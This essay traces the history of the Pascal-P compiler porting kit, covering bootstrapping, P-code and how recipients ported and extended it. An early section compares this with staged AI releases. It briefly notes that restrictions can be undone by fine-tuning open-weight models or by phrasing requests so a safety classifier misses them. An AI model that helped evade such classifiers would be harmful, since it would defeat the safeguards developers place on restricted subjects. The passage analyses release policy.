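# Pascal-P and staged AI release: how far the comparison holds

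## Self-compiling compilers and staged AI release

Niklaus Wirth designed the programming language Pascal at ETH Zurich and published it in 1970. It spread quickly, first to universities and later to home computers, and owed much of that spread to Pascal-P, a compiler for a reduced version of the language. Wirth's group distributed several versions of Pascal-P between 1973 and 1976. People who wanted Pascal on their own make of computer got the reduced version running first and could then use it to build a fuller one.

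AI developers also release systems in reduced or restricted form before the full version, or instead of it. A company may publish a small model before a large one, give selected testers access before the public, or open a system to everyone but block some subjects. This resembles the Pascal-P approach, which worked, but the motives differ. Wirth's group cut Pascal down so that it would run on many machines, while AI developers usually stage releases at least partly because they worry about what people could do with the full system.

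### Compilers, interpreters and subsets

A processor can run only its own machine code, a set of very simple numbered instructions that differs from one make of computer to another. Programmers therefore write source code in a more readable language such as Pascal, and a compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into machine code.

Any compiler involves three languages: the one it accepts, the one it produces, and the one it is written in. *Compiler Construction and Bootstrapping*, a textbook chapter by Terry, describes the common case of a programmer who has a new machine with a C compiler and wants to use another language, X. The programmer writes an X compiler in C and compiles it with the C compiler, which produces an X compiler in machine code. Terry calls C the host language in this case, and people who later write programs in X don't need to know about it.

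Compilers also divide into a front end, which analyzes the source code and checks it against the rules of the language, and a back end, which generates the target instructions. Most of the front end is machine-independent, but the back end depends heavily on the machine, so most of the work of moving a compiler to a different computer is in the back end.

An interpreter, by contrast, analyzes and carries out a program's instructions one at a time, without producing a translated program. This is slow because the interpreter has to analyze an instruction again each time the program reaches it. But an interpreter for simple instructions is fairly easy to write, so some systems combine a compiler with an interpreter. The compiler translates the source code into simple instructions for an imaginary computer, and the interpreter carries them out on the real machine. Pascal-P was one of the best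 known early systems of this type, and the instructions for its imaginary computer were called P-code.

A subset of a language is the language with some features removed. Any program in the subset is also a program in the full language and does the same thing there, but many programs in the full language fall outside the subset. Subsets were a common way to save computing resources at the time. ETH defined one called Pascal-S for its own students and built a smaller compiler for it, to save resources rather than to protect the students from the missing features. Wirth explains in *50 Years of Pascal* that computing time and memory on the university's large machine were scarce.

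### A compiler in its own language

The abstract of *The programming language pascal* (Wirth, 1971), the paper that introduced Pascal, describes a working compiler for the CDC 6000, a family of large American computers, as "expressed entirely in terms of Pascal itself". This is puzzling because a compiler written in Pascal needs a Pascal compiler before it can run.

A Pascal compiler written in Pascal has to be built by some other method only once. That first working version, however slow or clumsy, can compile the compiler's Pascal source, and the compiler can then compile its own successors. Programmers call this bootstrapping. Terry illustrates it with assembly language, a readable notation for machine code. A programmer first writes, directly in machine code, a translator for a tiny subset of the notation, which may do little more than turn instruction names into binary numbers. The programmer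 then uses that subset to write a translator for a larger one, and repeats the step until the translator handles the full language.

Each step in such a chain depends on the previous subset being large enough to write the next translator in. A subset of Pascal with arithmetic but no way to handle text might be useful for adding up figures, but nobody could write a compiler in it, so its users couldn't build a larger subset with it. Anyone running a subset large enough to express its own compiler can extend it without outside tools.

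Terry gives several reasons to bootstrap a compiler despite the trouble. A compiler is a large and demanding program, so writing one in the new language is a serious test of that language. Further development no longer depends on other people's translators. An improvement to the back end also benefits both the programs being compiled and the compiler itself. If a programmer rewrites the back end to generate faster code, compiling the new source with the old compiler produces a compiler that generates fast code but still runs at the old speed. Compiling the same source again with this new compiler produces one that also runs fast. *Compiler Construction*, an essay on Wirth's methods by Mössenböck, who worked with him in Zurich, also cites the test of the language and the double gain in speed. It lists writing a compiler in its own language among Wirth's guiding principles.

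Terry's remaining reason is that self-compilation tests the compiler. A compiler that compiles its own source code should reproduce its own machine code exactly, and a programmer can check this by comparing the two files. The test misses errors in features that the compiler's source code never uses, but it takes little effort and has a yes-or-no result, which is useful for a program too long for most people to verify by reading.

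### The first Pascal compiler, 1969 to 1970

Wirth's group took an indirect route to a self-compiling compiler. In 1969 its computer had an assembler, an Algol compiler and a Fortran compiler. In *Good Ideas, Through the Looking Glass*, Wirth (2005) recalled that the Algol compiler was too poor to rely on and that writing assembler code was considered dishonorable, which left Fortran, the standard language for scientific calculation. The group planned to write a compiler in Fortran for a substantial subset of Pascal, translate that compiler into Pascal, and then bootstrap to the full language.

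Writing the Fortran version took about a man-year, but its structure made it impossible to translate into Pascal. A compiler has to keep a table of every name in the source code and what the name stands for. Pascal suits such a table very well because it has records, which bundle different kinds of data into one unit, and pointers, which link those units together. Fortran had neither, so the group had forced its tables into arrays, which are numbered rows of values. Fortran also did not allow recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Recursive procedures naturally follow the nesting of statements inside statements in source code. Without them, the group had used a complicated method that stored Pascal's grammar in arrays and matrices. A faithful translation would have kept these workarounds, so the group had to redesign the compiler from scratch to get any benefit from Pascal.

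Wirth's recollections do not quite agree. In the 2021 article *50 Years of Pascal*, Wirth describes the reverse plan, in which the compiler was to be written in Pascal first and then translated by hand into Fortran. The 2005 account is much more detailed, and the order probably matters less than the cause of the failure, which both accounts give as Fortran's lack of records. In a differently worded version of the 2021 article, Wirth said more broadly that it was impossible to carry a program from a structured language into an unstructured one.

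For the second attempt, the group wrote the compiler in Pascal from the start, with no way to run it. Wirth names the three implementers as U. Ammann, E. Marmier and R. Schild in a passage reproduced in the FreeBSD forum thread *Why did python took over scheme/lisp in popularity*. When they believed the program was complete, Schild went home for two weeks and translated it by hand into Scallop, a low-level language by M. Engeli that had a compiler on the CDC machine. According to the 2005 account, the compiler was translating its first test programs correctly a few days after Schild returned. Wirth attributed this success to the lack of tools, arguing that programmers who cannot test take more care, but this is one designer's impression of one project.

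The group used the Scallop translation to compile the Pascal text and threw it away immediately after that first bootstrap. They then used each version of the compiler to help build the next, which handled more of Pascal and generated better code. The compiler was complete by the middle of 1970. *Pascal-P*, a history by Moore, a programmer who has since extended the Zurich compiler, also describes a hand translation into Scallop followed by a compiler that compiled itself.

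This compiler generated code for CDC computers only. When other universities asked for help with different machines, Wirth proposed a compiler for a hypothetical computer simple enough for each university to imitate with the tools it already had. According to Moore, the language was reduced because computers of the 1970s had little memory and bootstrapping a new compiler used a lot of it. A compiler for a subset needed less memory, so it could get started on a small machine, and the people who received Pascal-P were supposed to extend it to the full language once it was running.

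### AI models and the three ways of staging a release

An AI model of the kind that answers questions and writes software consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights automatically. A program repeatedly runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A model's size usually means the number of its weights, which ranges from millions to trillions.

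A reader of a Pascal compiler's source code can find the procedure that handles loops. An AI model has no separate procedure for each capability, meaning each kind of task it can do, such as finding flaws in software. It acquires its capabilities together in training, and researchers can only partly trace them to particular weights.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline certain requests. Other people can also fine-tune a model for their own ends if they have its weights. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download, run and alter it. Otherwise, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can change the terms or withdraw the model at any time.

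Staged release means making such a system available in steps. A developer can stage by size, training several models and publishing the smaller ones first, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The small model in such a series is normally trained separately rather than cut out of the large one, although the two may share a design and training data.

Staging by user means releasing one model to a limited group, perhaps security researchers or companies that the developer has vetted, and widening the group later. The model itself isn't reduced, and early testers and later customers may use identical weights, so of the three methods this one least resembles a language subset.

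A developer can also stage a release by subject, giving the public a capable model while withholding its help on chosen topics, as Anthropic has done with its models Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Developers usually do this with a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags those on restricted subjects. The system may refuse a flagged request or fall back to a weaker model. A developer can combine several of these methods, for instance by lifting the block on a subject for users it has vetted.

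### Five properties to test

Pascal-P was released as a reduced system that other people could extend. This approach depended on five properties that people usually take for granted in a programming language. It is much less clear whether a staged AI release has them too.

Experience with the early stage of Pascal-P helped predict the next, because programs that worked in the subset would work the same way in full Pascal. A developer who releases AI in stages similarly expects to learn something about what will happen at the next step by watching how people use a small model, or how a small group uses a large one. That expectation is reasonable only if the next step resembles the last in the respects that matter.

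The subset also had an exact boundary, so a compiler could check whether a program stayed within it by applying fixed rules of grammar and type. Requests to an AI model, however, come in ordinary language, whose grammar does not separate permitted subjects from restricted ones. A medical student and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how a toxin acts on the nerves.

Designers can often remove a feature from a programming language without damaging the rest. When Wirth designed Pascal, he dropped one of Algol's ways of passing values to procedures because programmers rarely used it and it complicated the compiler, and Pascal was no worse without it. But the lost year with Fortran showed that without records and recursion, a whole style of writing compilers is impossible. A language designer can find such dependencies by reading the code. For an AI model, developers would have to find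 out whether they could remove its skill at finding software flaws without also removing its skill at writing software, and there is no source code that would show them.

A compiler for a subset of a language contains no code for the features it omits. A model behind a safety classifier is different because the full capability is still in the weights, and the classifier controls only what gets through. The nearest equivalent to Pascal-P would be a model that never acquired the capability. One way to attempt this is data filtering, which means removing documents on the chosen subject before training begins. How well filtering works is an empirical question.

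The last property is that recipients could extend the system. They had the Pascal-P compiler's source code, written in a language the compiler itself could translate, so anyone with the skill and patience could add what was missing, and Wirth's group was glad if they did. The motive for restricting an AI release is different, which makes this property a problem. If outsiders can restore what the developer held back, by fine-tuning an open-weight model or by wording their requests so that a classifier misses them, the restriction has failed. A developer who prevents this keeps the restriction effective but gives up the feature of Pascal-P that its recipients valued most.

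## How the Pascal-P subset and porting kit worked

The Zurich group wrote one Pascal compiler for Wirth's hypothetical computer, and each university wrote a much smaller program that made its own machine imitate that computer. This avoided writing much the same large compiler separately for each university's machine.

Work on Pascal-P began in the summer of 1972, according to Moore's history *Pascal-P*. Two implementers at the University of Tokyo, in a 1976 letter to the Pascal Newsletter, a bulletin for users of the language, credited the compiler to Urs Ammann, who also built the Zurich group's compiler for the CDC 6000. Nori, Ammann, H. H. Nägeli and Kathleen Jensen, who wrote the Pascal manual with Wirth, supplied the implementation notes that came with the compiler, *The PASCAL &lt;P&gt; Compiler* (1974). Christian Jacobi later handled distribution from Zurich.

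In a July 1976 notice, Jacobi listed the versions to date. The group had released two early systems, both called P1, in March and July 1973, and P2 in May 1974. Jacobi announced P3 and P4, which came out together, in the same notice. Zurich released no further versions.

### The hypothetical computer and P-code

*Pascal Implementation*, Pemberton and Daniels's commentary on the whole of P4, describes the hypothetical computer in detail. The computer's memory holds the program's instructions in one area and its data in another. Most of the data is on a stack, a pile of values that instructions normally add to or remove from only at the top. The processor has five registers, cells that each hold a single number. One holds the position of the current instruction, and the other four mark positions in the data area, such as the top of the stack.

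Real processors usually also have registers for calculation, whose number and purpose vary by make, and a compiler has to decide which values to keep in which register. A stack machine requires no such choice, because every calculation takes its inputs from the top of the stack and leaves its result there. This makes the compiler simpler and the machine easy to imitate, since any computer can treat part of its memory as a stack.

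When a program calls a procedure, the machine reserves a block on the stack, called a stack frame. In P4 the first five cells of the frame, numbered 0 to 4, hold administrative information, such as where to continue when the procedure ends. The procedure's parameters come next, followed by its local variables and working space.

Pemberton and Daniels print the P-code for a short program that divides one number by another through repeated subtraction. In its main procedure, the parameter r occupies cell 5 of the frame and the variable q, which counts the subtractions, occupies cell 6. The Pascal statement q := q + 1 adds one to q, and the compiler translates it into four instructions. If q holds 2 beforehand, they have the following effects:

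| Instruction | What the machine does | Working values on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| lodi 0 6 | Copies the integer in cell 6 (q) to the top of the stack | 2 |
| ldci 1 | Puts the constant 1 on top | 2, 1 |
| adi | Replaces the top two integers with their sum | 3 |
| stri 0 6 | Removes the top integer and stores it in cell 6 | none |

The letter i in each name stands for integer. The 0 in the first and last lines means q belongs to the procedure now running, while a higher number would refer to an enclosing procedure.

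A loop needs only a comparison and two jumps. The same program repeats its subtraction while r is at least as large as another number, b. The P-code loads r and b and compares them with the instruction geqi, which leaves true or false on the stack. The next instruction, fjp, removes that value and jumps past the end of the loop if the value is false. After the subtraction, an unconditional jump leads back to the comparison.

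An interpreter for this code is a loop that fetches an instruction, finds the matching case in a long list and carries out a few simple operations. P4 had 62 instructions by Pemberton and Daniels' count, plus standard procedures for tasks such as reading a number or writing a line. Most take only a line or two of Pascal to implement.

### Why there were two versions in 1976

P3 and P4 had much the same improvements over P2 but generated code for different hypothetical computers. In his notice in the Pascal Newsletter, Jacobi mentions that all known bugs were corrected, that the compiler no longer depended on one character set, and that checks were made while a program ran, for example that it did not read past the end of an array.

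On the P2 machine, some instructions worked on several types of value. The interpreter therefore had to label each value on the stack as, say, an integer or a real number (a number with a fractional part), and check the labels as the program ran. P4 had more instructions, and each either handled only one type or carried a letter for the type, like the i in lodi. A Pascal compiler knows the type of every value before the program runs, so it could choose the right instruction in advance, and the interpreter no longer needed the labels. The compiler also inserted instructions to convert integers to real numbers, a conversion the P2 machine had done automatically.

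The new machine allowed more efficient implementations, but P2 interpreters could not run its code. Some recipients had by then put a lot of work into P2 interpreters or into programs that translated P2 code into machine code. P3 gave them the improved compiler but still generated code for the old machine. Jacobi put "full" in quotation marks when describing P3's compatibility with P2, presumably because the new compiler marked the end of its output slightly differently.

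### What the kit contained

Customers who filled in the 1976 order form and paid 160 Swiss francs received a package with these parts:

- the P4 compiler in Pascal
- the same compiler in P-code
- an assembler and interpreter for P-code, in Pascal
- the implementation notes, with a list of updates
- the P3 compiler in Pascal, with line numbers to show where it differed from P2

The price covered a small tape, postage and the work of preparing the compiler. People with access to a CDC 6000 already had a Pascal compiler and could buy a version to experiment with for 80 francs. George Richmond at the University of Colorado and Carroll Morgan at the University of Sydney distributed the kit in their regions.

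The kit included an interpreter written in Pascal, although its recipients could not yet run Pascal. According to the order form, this interpreter was for documentation. It defined each P-code instruction exactly, so a programmer could read it and write an equivalent in assembly language or Fortran. Recipients could run the P-code version of the compiler first, because it needed only an interpreter.

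The P-code varied between customers because it refers to variables by memory location, which depends on how many memory cells each type of value occupies. A cell on the CDC machine held 60 bits, enough for an integer, a real number or a character, so each took one cell. On a machine with 8-bit cells, an integer might take four cells and a character one, which would shift every variable stored after an integer. Customers therefore had to state the sizes for their machine on the form, and details such as the largest integer and the range of character numbers. The distributor then generated matching P-code.

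Some of these parameters had a minimum for anyone who wanted to compile the compiler. Strings had to hold at least 12 characters, and sets had to hold at least 48 elements, which was exactly the limit in the kit's own interpreter. (A set in Pascal is a collection of values from a small range, typically stored as a row of bits.) Many Pascal programs could run on a machine with smaller sets, but the compiler probably needed this size because it used sets to hold groups of Pascal's basic symbols, such as "begin", "then" and the semicolon, which determined where it resumed after an error in a program.

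The parameters did not cover every difference between machines. Engineers at Systems Engineering Laboratories, a computer manufacturer, reported in the Pascal Newsletter that they had followed the example on the P2 order form and chosen different sizes for characters and integers. P2 loaded a single character as if it were an integer, so the two had to be the same size. The engineers had to order a second tape. P4 distinguished character constants from integers.

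### A port, step by step

Suppose a programmer has received the kit and has a computer with an assembler but no Pascal compiler. The programmer first writes the P-code interpreter, together with a small assembler that turns the names of P-code instructions into numbers. The kit's version is about 1,000 lines of Pascal. Translating the interpreter by hand is far less work than translating the compiler, which has about 4,000 lines, according to the lecture slides *Pascal P4 System*, and is much more intricate.

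The interpreter has to be reliable before anything else can work. *A Pascal P-Code Interpreter for the Stanford Emmy* (Alpert, 1979) describes a port to a computer at Stanford University. A nearby laboratory already had a working Pascal compiler, so Alpert compiled a simple test program there and used it to find faults in the new interpreter and assembler. Alpert brought over the compiler only after several rounds of this. By then, most of the remaining faults were in the upper layers, and Alpert rarely had to follow the interpreter one instruction at a time.

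Some of the trouble arose because the two machines used different character sets, so they stored the same characters as different numbers. When a program chose between several actions according to a character, the compiler at the laboratory built a jump table in its own machine's character order, which led to the wrong actions on the new machine. Alpert had the compiler changed to generate code for another character set, and the interpreter translated characters as it read them.

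Next, the programmer loads the P-code version of the compiler and runs it on the interpreter. The compiler reads a Pascal program and writes P-code, which the same interpreter can run. The machine now has a working but slow Pascal system. In *Pascal-S*, a report on another system with an interpreter, Wirth considered it normal for interpreted programs to run 30 times slower than reasonably good compiled code, and called a factor of 20 "very good".

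The third step is to have the compiler translate its own source code. If the source code and parameters are the same, the output should match the P-code that came in the kit, so this is a demanding test of the interpreter. The programmer can then change the compiler by editing its Pascal source and compiling it locally, without relying on Zurich for new P-code.

The programmer can use this ability to get rid of the interpreter. Nearly all of P4's output passes through a few procedures, such as gen0 and gen1, that write P-code instructions. The programmer writes replacements that produce machine code for the local computer, then compiles the altered source twice, as after any change to a back end. The second compilation produces a compiler that runs directly on the computer.

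Recipients could also get machine code by leaving the compiler unchanged and writing a program that replaces each P-code instruction with a short series of machine instructions. They could also start without the kit's P-code. Pemberton and Daniels mention asking someone with a Pascal compiler on another machine to compile the kit's compiler, then using the result to translate the compiler's source into P-code. They also mention translating the whole compiler by hand into another language, which they consider harder. In both cases the compiler still generated P-code, so the recipient needed an interpreter or a translator for it.

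The last step is to add the missing parts of Pascal. The programmer has to write the code that handles each new feature without using that feature, because the existing compiler would reject code that used it. After one compilation, the new compiler accepts the feature, and later versions of its source can use it. Putting this step last kept the compiler small during the early stages, when memory was tightest.

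### What the subset left out

Moore explains in *The P4 compiler* that the Zurich group removed language details the compiler did not use in its own source code. This left a self-sufficient subset, meaning one in which its own compiler could still be written. The group made these cuts so that the reduced compiler could compile itself, not out of caution.

The group apparently left out only features that the compiler could do without, but it did not leave out all such features. P4 kept real numbers and six mathematical functions, including sine and logarithm, which a compiler hardly needs. Alpert called the result "a large subset", and Moore's later work supports this. In *Pascal-P*, Moore estimates that a version extended to full Pascal was perhaps 30 percent larger than P4, including a table of error messages that P4 lacked.

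The list of omissions below comes mainly from Pemberton and Daniels, who index every line on which the compiler can report an error. Error 399 originally referred to one particular kind of array, but P4 used it for anything "not implemented", and it occurs on 18 lines. Comparing these lines with the list of procedures in the compiler shows which features it rejected. A few other features were missing because their names were not defined in the compiler. The right-hand column gives a workaround for each omission.

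| Left out of P4 | Substitute within the subset |
|---|---|
| Passing a procedure or function to another procedure as an argument | Pass a number, and use it to choose which procedure to call |
| Jumping out of a procedure with goto | Set a variable, and test it after the procedure ends |
| pack and unpack, which copy arrays to and from a compact form | Copy the elements one at a time in a loop |
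| round, which rounds a real number | For positive numbers, add 0.5 and drop the fraction |
| dispose, which frees the memory of one item | Keep a list of unused items and reuse them |
| Printing a real number with a chosen number of decimals | Calculate and print the digits separately |
| Text strings above a fixed length | Split the text into several strings |
| Files other than four fixed text files | None in general |
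| reset and rewrite, which start a file again from the beginning | None in general |

The standard names page, which starts a new page of printed output, and maxint, which stands for the largest integer, were missing too.

Most of these omissions made programs longer or clumsier without making any calculation impossible. Given enough memory, a language with arithmetic, arrays, conditions and loops can express any computation that another programming language can. Recipients could extend Pascal-P because a compiler for full Pascal could be written in it. The limits on files were a partial exception because they restricted a program's access to the outside world. A P4 program could not open a fifth file or, as Pemberton and Daniels note, read its second input file more than once. A recipient had to change the compiler and interpreter to lift these limits, although Pemberton and Daniels call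 adding reset and rewrite trivial.

The compiler could also easily lose its ability to compile itself. The copy of P4 on Pemberton's website, which contains small changes for modern compilers, needs two lines disabled before it can compile itself. When Moore finished adapting and testing a copy in 2007, it was not quite able to compile itself, and Moore concluded that nobody had used that copy to do so for some time. These are later copies, so they do not show that the 1976 release had the fault. But small changes that cause no trouble in ordinary use can break this ability, and the only way to be sure that a copy still has it is to make the copy compile itself.

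### How exact the boundary was

The group could define a clear subset of Pascal because they had an exact description of the language. Wirth had defined the grammar as a set of formal rules. In *Pascal User Manual and Report*, Jensen and Wirth published the definition and asked anyone who added features to label them clearly as extensions. Other people could therefore check whether a feature belonged to the language.

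The compiler's structure follows the grammar. It has one procedure for each kind of statement, and each procedure checks that the right symbols appear in the right order. *Pascal P4 System* shows the procedure for the while loop. It calls another procedure to compile the condition, checks that the next word is "do", reports error 54 if it is not, and then compiles the statement to be repeated. To leave out a feature, the group could put an error message where the code for it would have gone. The procedure for types, for instance, recognizes the word "file" and reports error 399.

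Grammar alone does not settle every case. P4 allows a goto that stays inside a procedure but not one that jumps out, and the two look the same. The compiler therefore looks up the destination in its tables, which record where each label belongs. This check still follows a fixed rule, and its result does not depend on the program's purpose.

The P4 compiler enforces nearly all of the limits, but it misses a few. It accepts Pascal's function eof, which tests whether a file has ended, for any of the input files. The kit's interpreter supports eof only for the main input file and stops the program with an error for the others. The interpreter also has room for only 15 parameters in a procedure call, and Pemberton and Daniels point out that nothing checks this.

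### Where Pascal-P was not a strict subset

Some Pascal-P programs were not valid in full Pascal, so the language was not strictly a subset. Pemberton and Daniels call it a "close variant of Pascal".

The most important difference is that programs free memory with dispose in full Pascal and with two procedures, mark and release, in P4. A program calls mark to record how much memory is in use, and a later call to release frees everything it has reserved since then. This is easy to implement because the machine only has to save one register and later restore it. The compiler itself relied on both procedures. Standard Pascal does not include them, so a program that uses them will not compile as standard Pascal without changes.

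P4 also handled files differently from standard Pascal. It provided two extra files, prd and prr, which the interpreter opened automatically. A standard Pascal program has to declare and open such files itself, so a P4 program that relied on this feature would need a few more lines to run in standard Pascal. From P3 on, readln without a file name read from the main input, as in full Pascal.

Some differences were probably accidents. Pemberton and Daniels note that P4 treated nil, the empty pointer, as a name that programs could redefine, although it should have been a reserved word. P4 also accepted a colon in place of the two dots in a range such as 1..10. The compiler's source code broke a rule of standard Pascal by passing part of a packed record to a procedure that could change it.

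These differences mattered little to recipients, because they were few and a standard compiler would reject most of the affected programs with an error message. Nearly everything a programmer learned from the subset, and nearly every program written in it, carried over to full Pascal. But this compatibility depended on the care of the subset's designers, because a language made by removing features can still be incompatible with the original if its designers add substitutes for them.

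### Pascal-S, a subset for students

ETH defined a separate subset, Pascal-S, for teaching its own students. First-year engineers, physicists and mathematicians learned programming with Pascal, and about 350 of them used an earlier system that R. Schild had built. It took less than 0.5 percent of the computing center's services, but operators collected and ran the students' jobs only four times a day. When the students got a terminal where they could submit their own jobs, Wirth wanted a system small enough to run each job separately and return the results quickly. Memory was scarcer than processor time, so he chose a simple compiler and a slow interpreter, and cut the language down to what the introductory courses taught.

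Pascal-S left out more of Pascal than Pascal-P did. It had no pointers, sets, subranges or programmer-defined lists of named values. It also lacked packed data, files other than the standard input and output, and the with statement, a shorthand for working with records. Only the omission of goto was meant to influence what users did. Wirth left it out "very deliberately", because students were supposed to learn to write well-structured programs.

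Wirth also insisted that Pascal-S be a strict subset of Pascal. The standard Pascal compiler had to accept every Pascal-S program unchanged, so that students could move to the full language in later courses "without noticing". They could switch at any time by exchanging one control card in their punched-card deck.

Pascal-S could not compile its own compiler as Wirth wrote it. The published source code, dated June 1975, uses sets, subranges, packed records, `with` and `goto`, all of which Pascal-S lacks. It also defines enumerated types for the language's symbols. A determined programmer could probably have rewritten it within the subset, using arrays instead of sets and numbers instead of named values. But ETH had no need to, because the full Pascal compiler on the same machine could recompile the whole Pascal-S system in 20 seconds.

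## What recipients did with Pascal-P

Unlike the students at ETH, most recipients of Pascal-P had no full compiler to switch to. They got the rest of the language only if they or someone else implemented it for their type of computer. Many reported their progress to the Pascal Newsletter, including how long the work took and what they still lacked.

### The early ports

In April 1973 H.-H. Nagel's group at the University of Hamburg received a preliminary version of Pascal-P and began adapting it to the DECsystem-10, a large computer that many people could use at once. By November their compiler could compile itself. According to the Pascal Newsletter (1974), it handled most of the revised Pascal language by April 1974. The group was still working to add procedures and functions as parameters, jumps out of a procedure, the function round, and mathematical functions such as sine and logarithm.

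The Hamburg compiler generated machine code directly, so its users did not need an interpreter. The Hamburg group held a "bug contest" and corrected the several critical errors and about a dozen minor ones it turned up. By then the group was teaching undergraduates with the compiler. It had also gone from receiving Pascal-P to distributing its own compiler within about a year, sending preliminary copies to universities in Oregon, California and Louisiana.

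Robert Deverill and Alfred Hartmann at the California Institute of Technology had a version running on an IBM 370. It allowed only the standard input and output files, and it lacked jumps out of procedures, procedures and functions as parameters, and the functions succ and pred, which give the next and previous values in a type such as characters. In Trondheim, Tore Amble and two students had built a version for the Univac 1108. It lacked procedures and functions as parameters, files other than the standard ones, and packed arrays and records, which store data compactly to save memory. Its compiled programs were rather slow because the compiler turned everything into calls to ready-made routines.

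Later recipients took anywhere from a few weeks to more than half a year to get the kit running. In a letter to the Pascal Newsletter (1976), engineers at Systems Engineering Laboratories put their effort at two man-months, including writing an interpreter in Fortran. Their compiler took about half an hour to compile itself. They liked the kit but thought improvements could have saved them at least a quarter of the work. The Foxboro Company, a maker of industrial controls, had spent about six programmer-months and had only just compiled its first test program. Its worst problems came from character codes. Its programmers discovered late in the project that the compiler's output represented some characters by their numbers on Zurich's CDC machine.

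At the University of Florida, Gilbert Hansen had a minicomputer with cassette drives, and the compiler's P-code was about 17,000 records long. Hansen split it into three parts on a larger computer, sent them over telephone lines to cassettes, and rejoined them on the minicomputer's disk.

### Twenty-nine runs in Wisconsin

Bruce Pumplin, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, described the most systematic test by a recipient in a letter of November 1975. An undergraduate there had written a P-code interpreter in Algol for a Burroughs B5700 in four weeks. The student had previously seen one Pascal program and taken one course in Burroughs Algol. Pumplin regarded this as proof that Pascal-P was easy to port. The only difficult areas were character sets, reading and writing text files, and operations on sets.

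Pumplin then tried the sample programs in Jensen and Wirth's manual, in 29 runs. Twenty programs compiled and ran without error. Three failed because Pascal-P required a program to name the file whenever it used a standard file procedure, a restriction Pumplin expected from the kit's notes. Full Pascal assumes the standard input or output if no file is named. One of these three programs sent the compiler into an infinite loop.

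Seven programs failed unexpectedly, because of omissions that the notes did not mention. One of them, FCOUNT, was also among the three expected failures.

| Programs | Feature missing from Pascal-P | Pumplin's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPH1, GRAPH2, CONVERT | The function round | Added a function of that name to each program, after which all three ran |
| SETOP, PRIMES, FCOUNT | Ranges inside a set, such as [a..b] | Listed every element in SETOP, which then ran, and expected similar changes to work in the others |
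| PRIMES | The functions succ and pred | Started adding them to the Wisconsin system |
| BISECT | Functions as parameters | None given |

The compiler's code defined the subset exactly, but recipients had no accurate description of it and had to discover some of its limits by running programs that failed. The 20 successes suggest that a program within the subset will behave as it does in full Pascal. The share of failures is probably a poor guide to how ordinary programs would fare, since the examples in a language manual are meant to show off the language's features.

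Pumplin judged the system unsuitable for students because of how it handled mistakes, not because of its missing features. It reported errors by number, without explanation. A mistyped name could make the compiler stop with a message about an invalid index, and Pumplin hesitated to predict what would happen on a computer that did not check indexes. The system also did not check whether values stayed within their declared ranges. An experienced programmer could put up with this while building a better compiler, but a beginner could not be expected to.

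### What Zurich could and could not change

Wirth replied to Pumplin's letter in January 1976 and agreed that Pascal-P was not fit for students. He explained that the group had produced it as a sideline and released it because of urgent requests. He had hoped that recipients would soon produce their own good compilers, and was surprised that requests for Pascal-P kept increasing. He now planned to improve it and suggested that distributors stop sending out copies until the work was done.

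Two days later Wirth's group had a list of intended improvements, which covered most of Pumplin's complaints. P3 and P4, announced that July, included succ and pred, assumed the standard files when a program named none, and checked array indexes and ranges at run time. P4 still lacked round, which was on the list, and procedures and functions as parameters, which were listed with the word "perhaps". Jacobi's notice about the release did not mention ranges inside sets.

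Pumplin's letter may have had little to do with these changes. Wirth wrote that the group already knew about most of the problems, and other recipients had complained as well. The University of Karlsruhe had compiled a German-language list of defects, which Arthur Sale at the University of Tasmania translated for the newsletter in September 1975. Karlsruhe and the Polish Academy of Sciences in Warsaw both reported a bug that made the compiler loop forever if a program ended too early. Sale was harsher about the kit than most and said its makers had given "far too little thought" to portability and documentation.

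Wirth could ask for a pause in deliveries, but he could not recall or repair the copies already in use. Their owners had to order and install the new version. In a release of this kind, the originator's corrections take effect only if recipients install them.

### Who had Pascal-P by 1976

The July 1976 issue of the Pascal Newsletter contained two lists of people working on Pascal compilers. One named 65 recipients who got P2 from the distributor in Colorado, 55 of them in the United States and the rest in Canada, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands. The recipients included computer manufacturers, a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and a small college in Virginia. Only three entries, those of Pumplin, Hansen and Systems Engineering Laboratories, had the status "complete", and four more were under way.

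The other 58 entries had no status because the editor gave one only where he knew it, so a missing status does not mean that the recipient had failed. Some of the tapes had gone out as recently as May 1976, and other recipients had probably ordered the kit out of curiosity. The list shows that a distributor could send out dozens of copies of a compiler and know what had become of only a few.

The other list had 30 groups in 13 countries, from Norway to India, and 21 of the groups had at least one complete compiler. These were mostly older projects, which may explain why so many more had finished. Only about half had started from Pascal-P. The rest had adapted Zurich's CDC compiler, taken another route or written a new compiler, so not all 21 successes can be credited to the porting kit.

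### How the versions diverged

"Complete" often meant that a group had finished what it set out to do, and a compiler described this way did not necessarily handle all of Pascal. The following versions all drew on Pascal-P to some degree, and the details come from their implementers' letters and notices.

| Version | Still missing | Added beyond standard Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, DECsystem-10, July 1975 | Procedures and functions as parameters, jumps out of a procedure | A loop statement with an exit in the middle, procedures for setting initial values |
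| Copenhagen, Univac 1100, July 1975 | dispose, some uses of files | The same kind of loop, a new notation for procedures as parameters |
| Twente, PDP-11, August 1975 | All but the standard files, jumps out of a procedure | Arrays of unspecified size as parameters, functions with results of any type |
| Budapest, CDC 3300, December 1975 | Real numbers, some of the features missing from P2 | None reported |
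| Tokyo, Hitac 8800/8700, February 1976 | None reported | Initial values for variables, new loop statements |

The Hamburg group had made its compiler much more useful since 1974. The compiler now had a tool for finding errors while a program ran, and one version could use mathematical functions from the Fortran library. But two of the gaps from April 1974 remained.

Some recipients made the language smaller. The Budapest group's first compiler, which they called the first in Hungary, left out real numbers, although the kit supported them. The group planned to write a compiler for standard Pascal next. C. Bron at Twente chose not to include sine, logarithm and similar functions, partly to reduce the work of building the system and partly to keep the compiler compact. Bron also thought a language should have few standard procedures.

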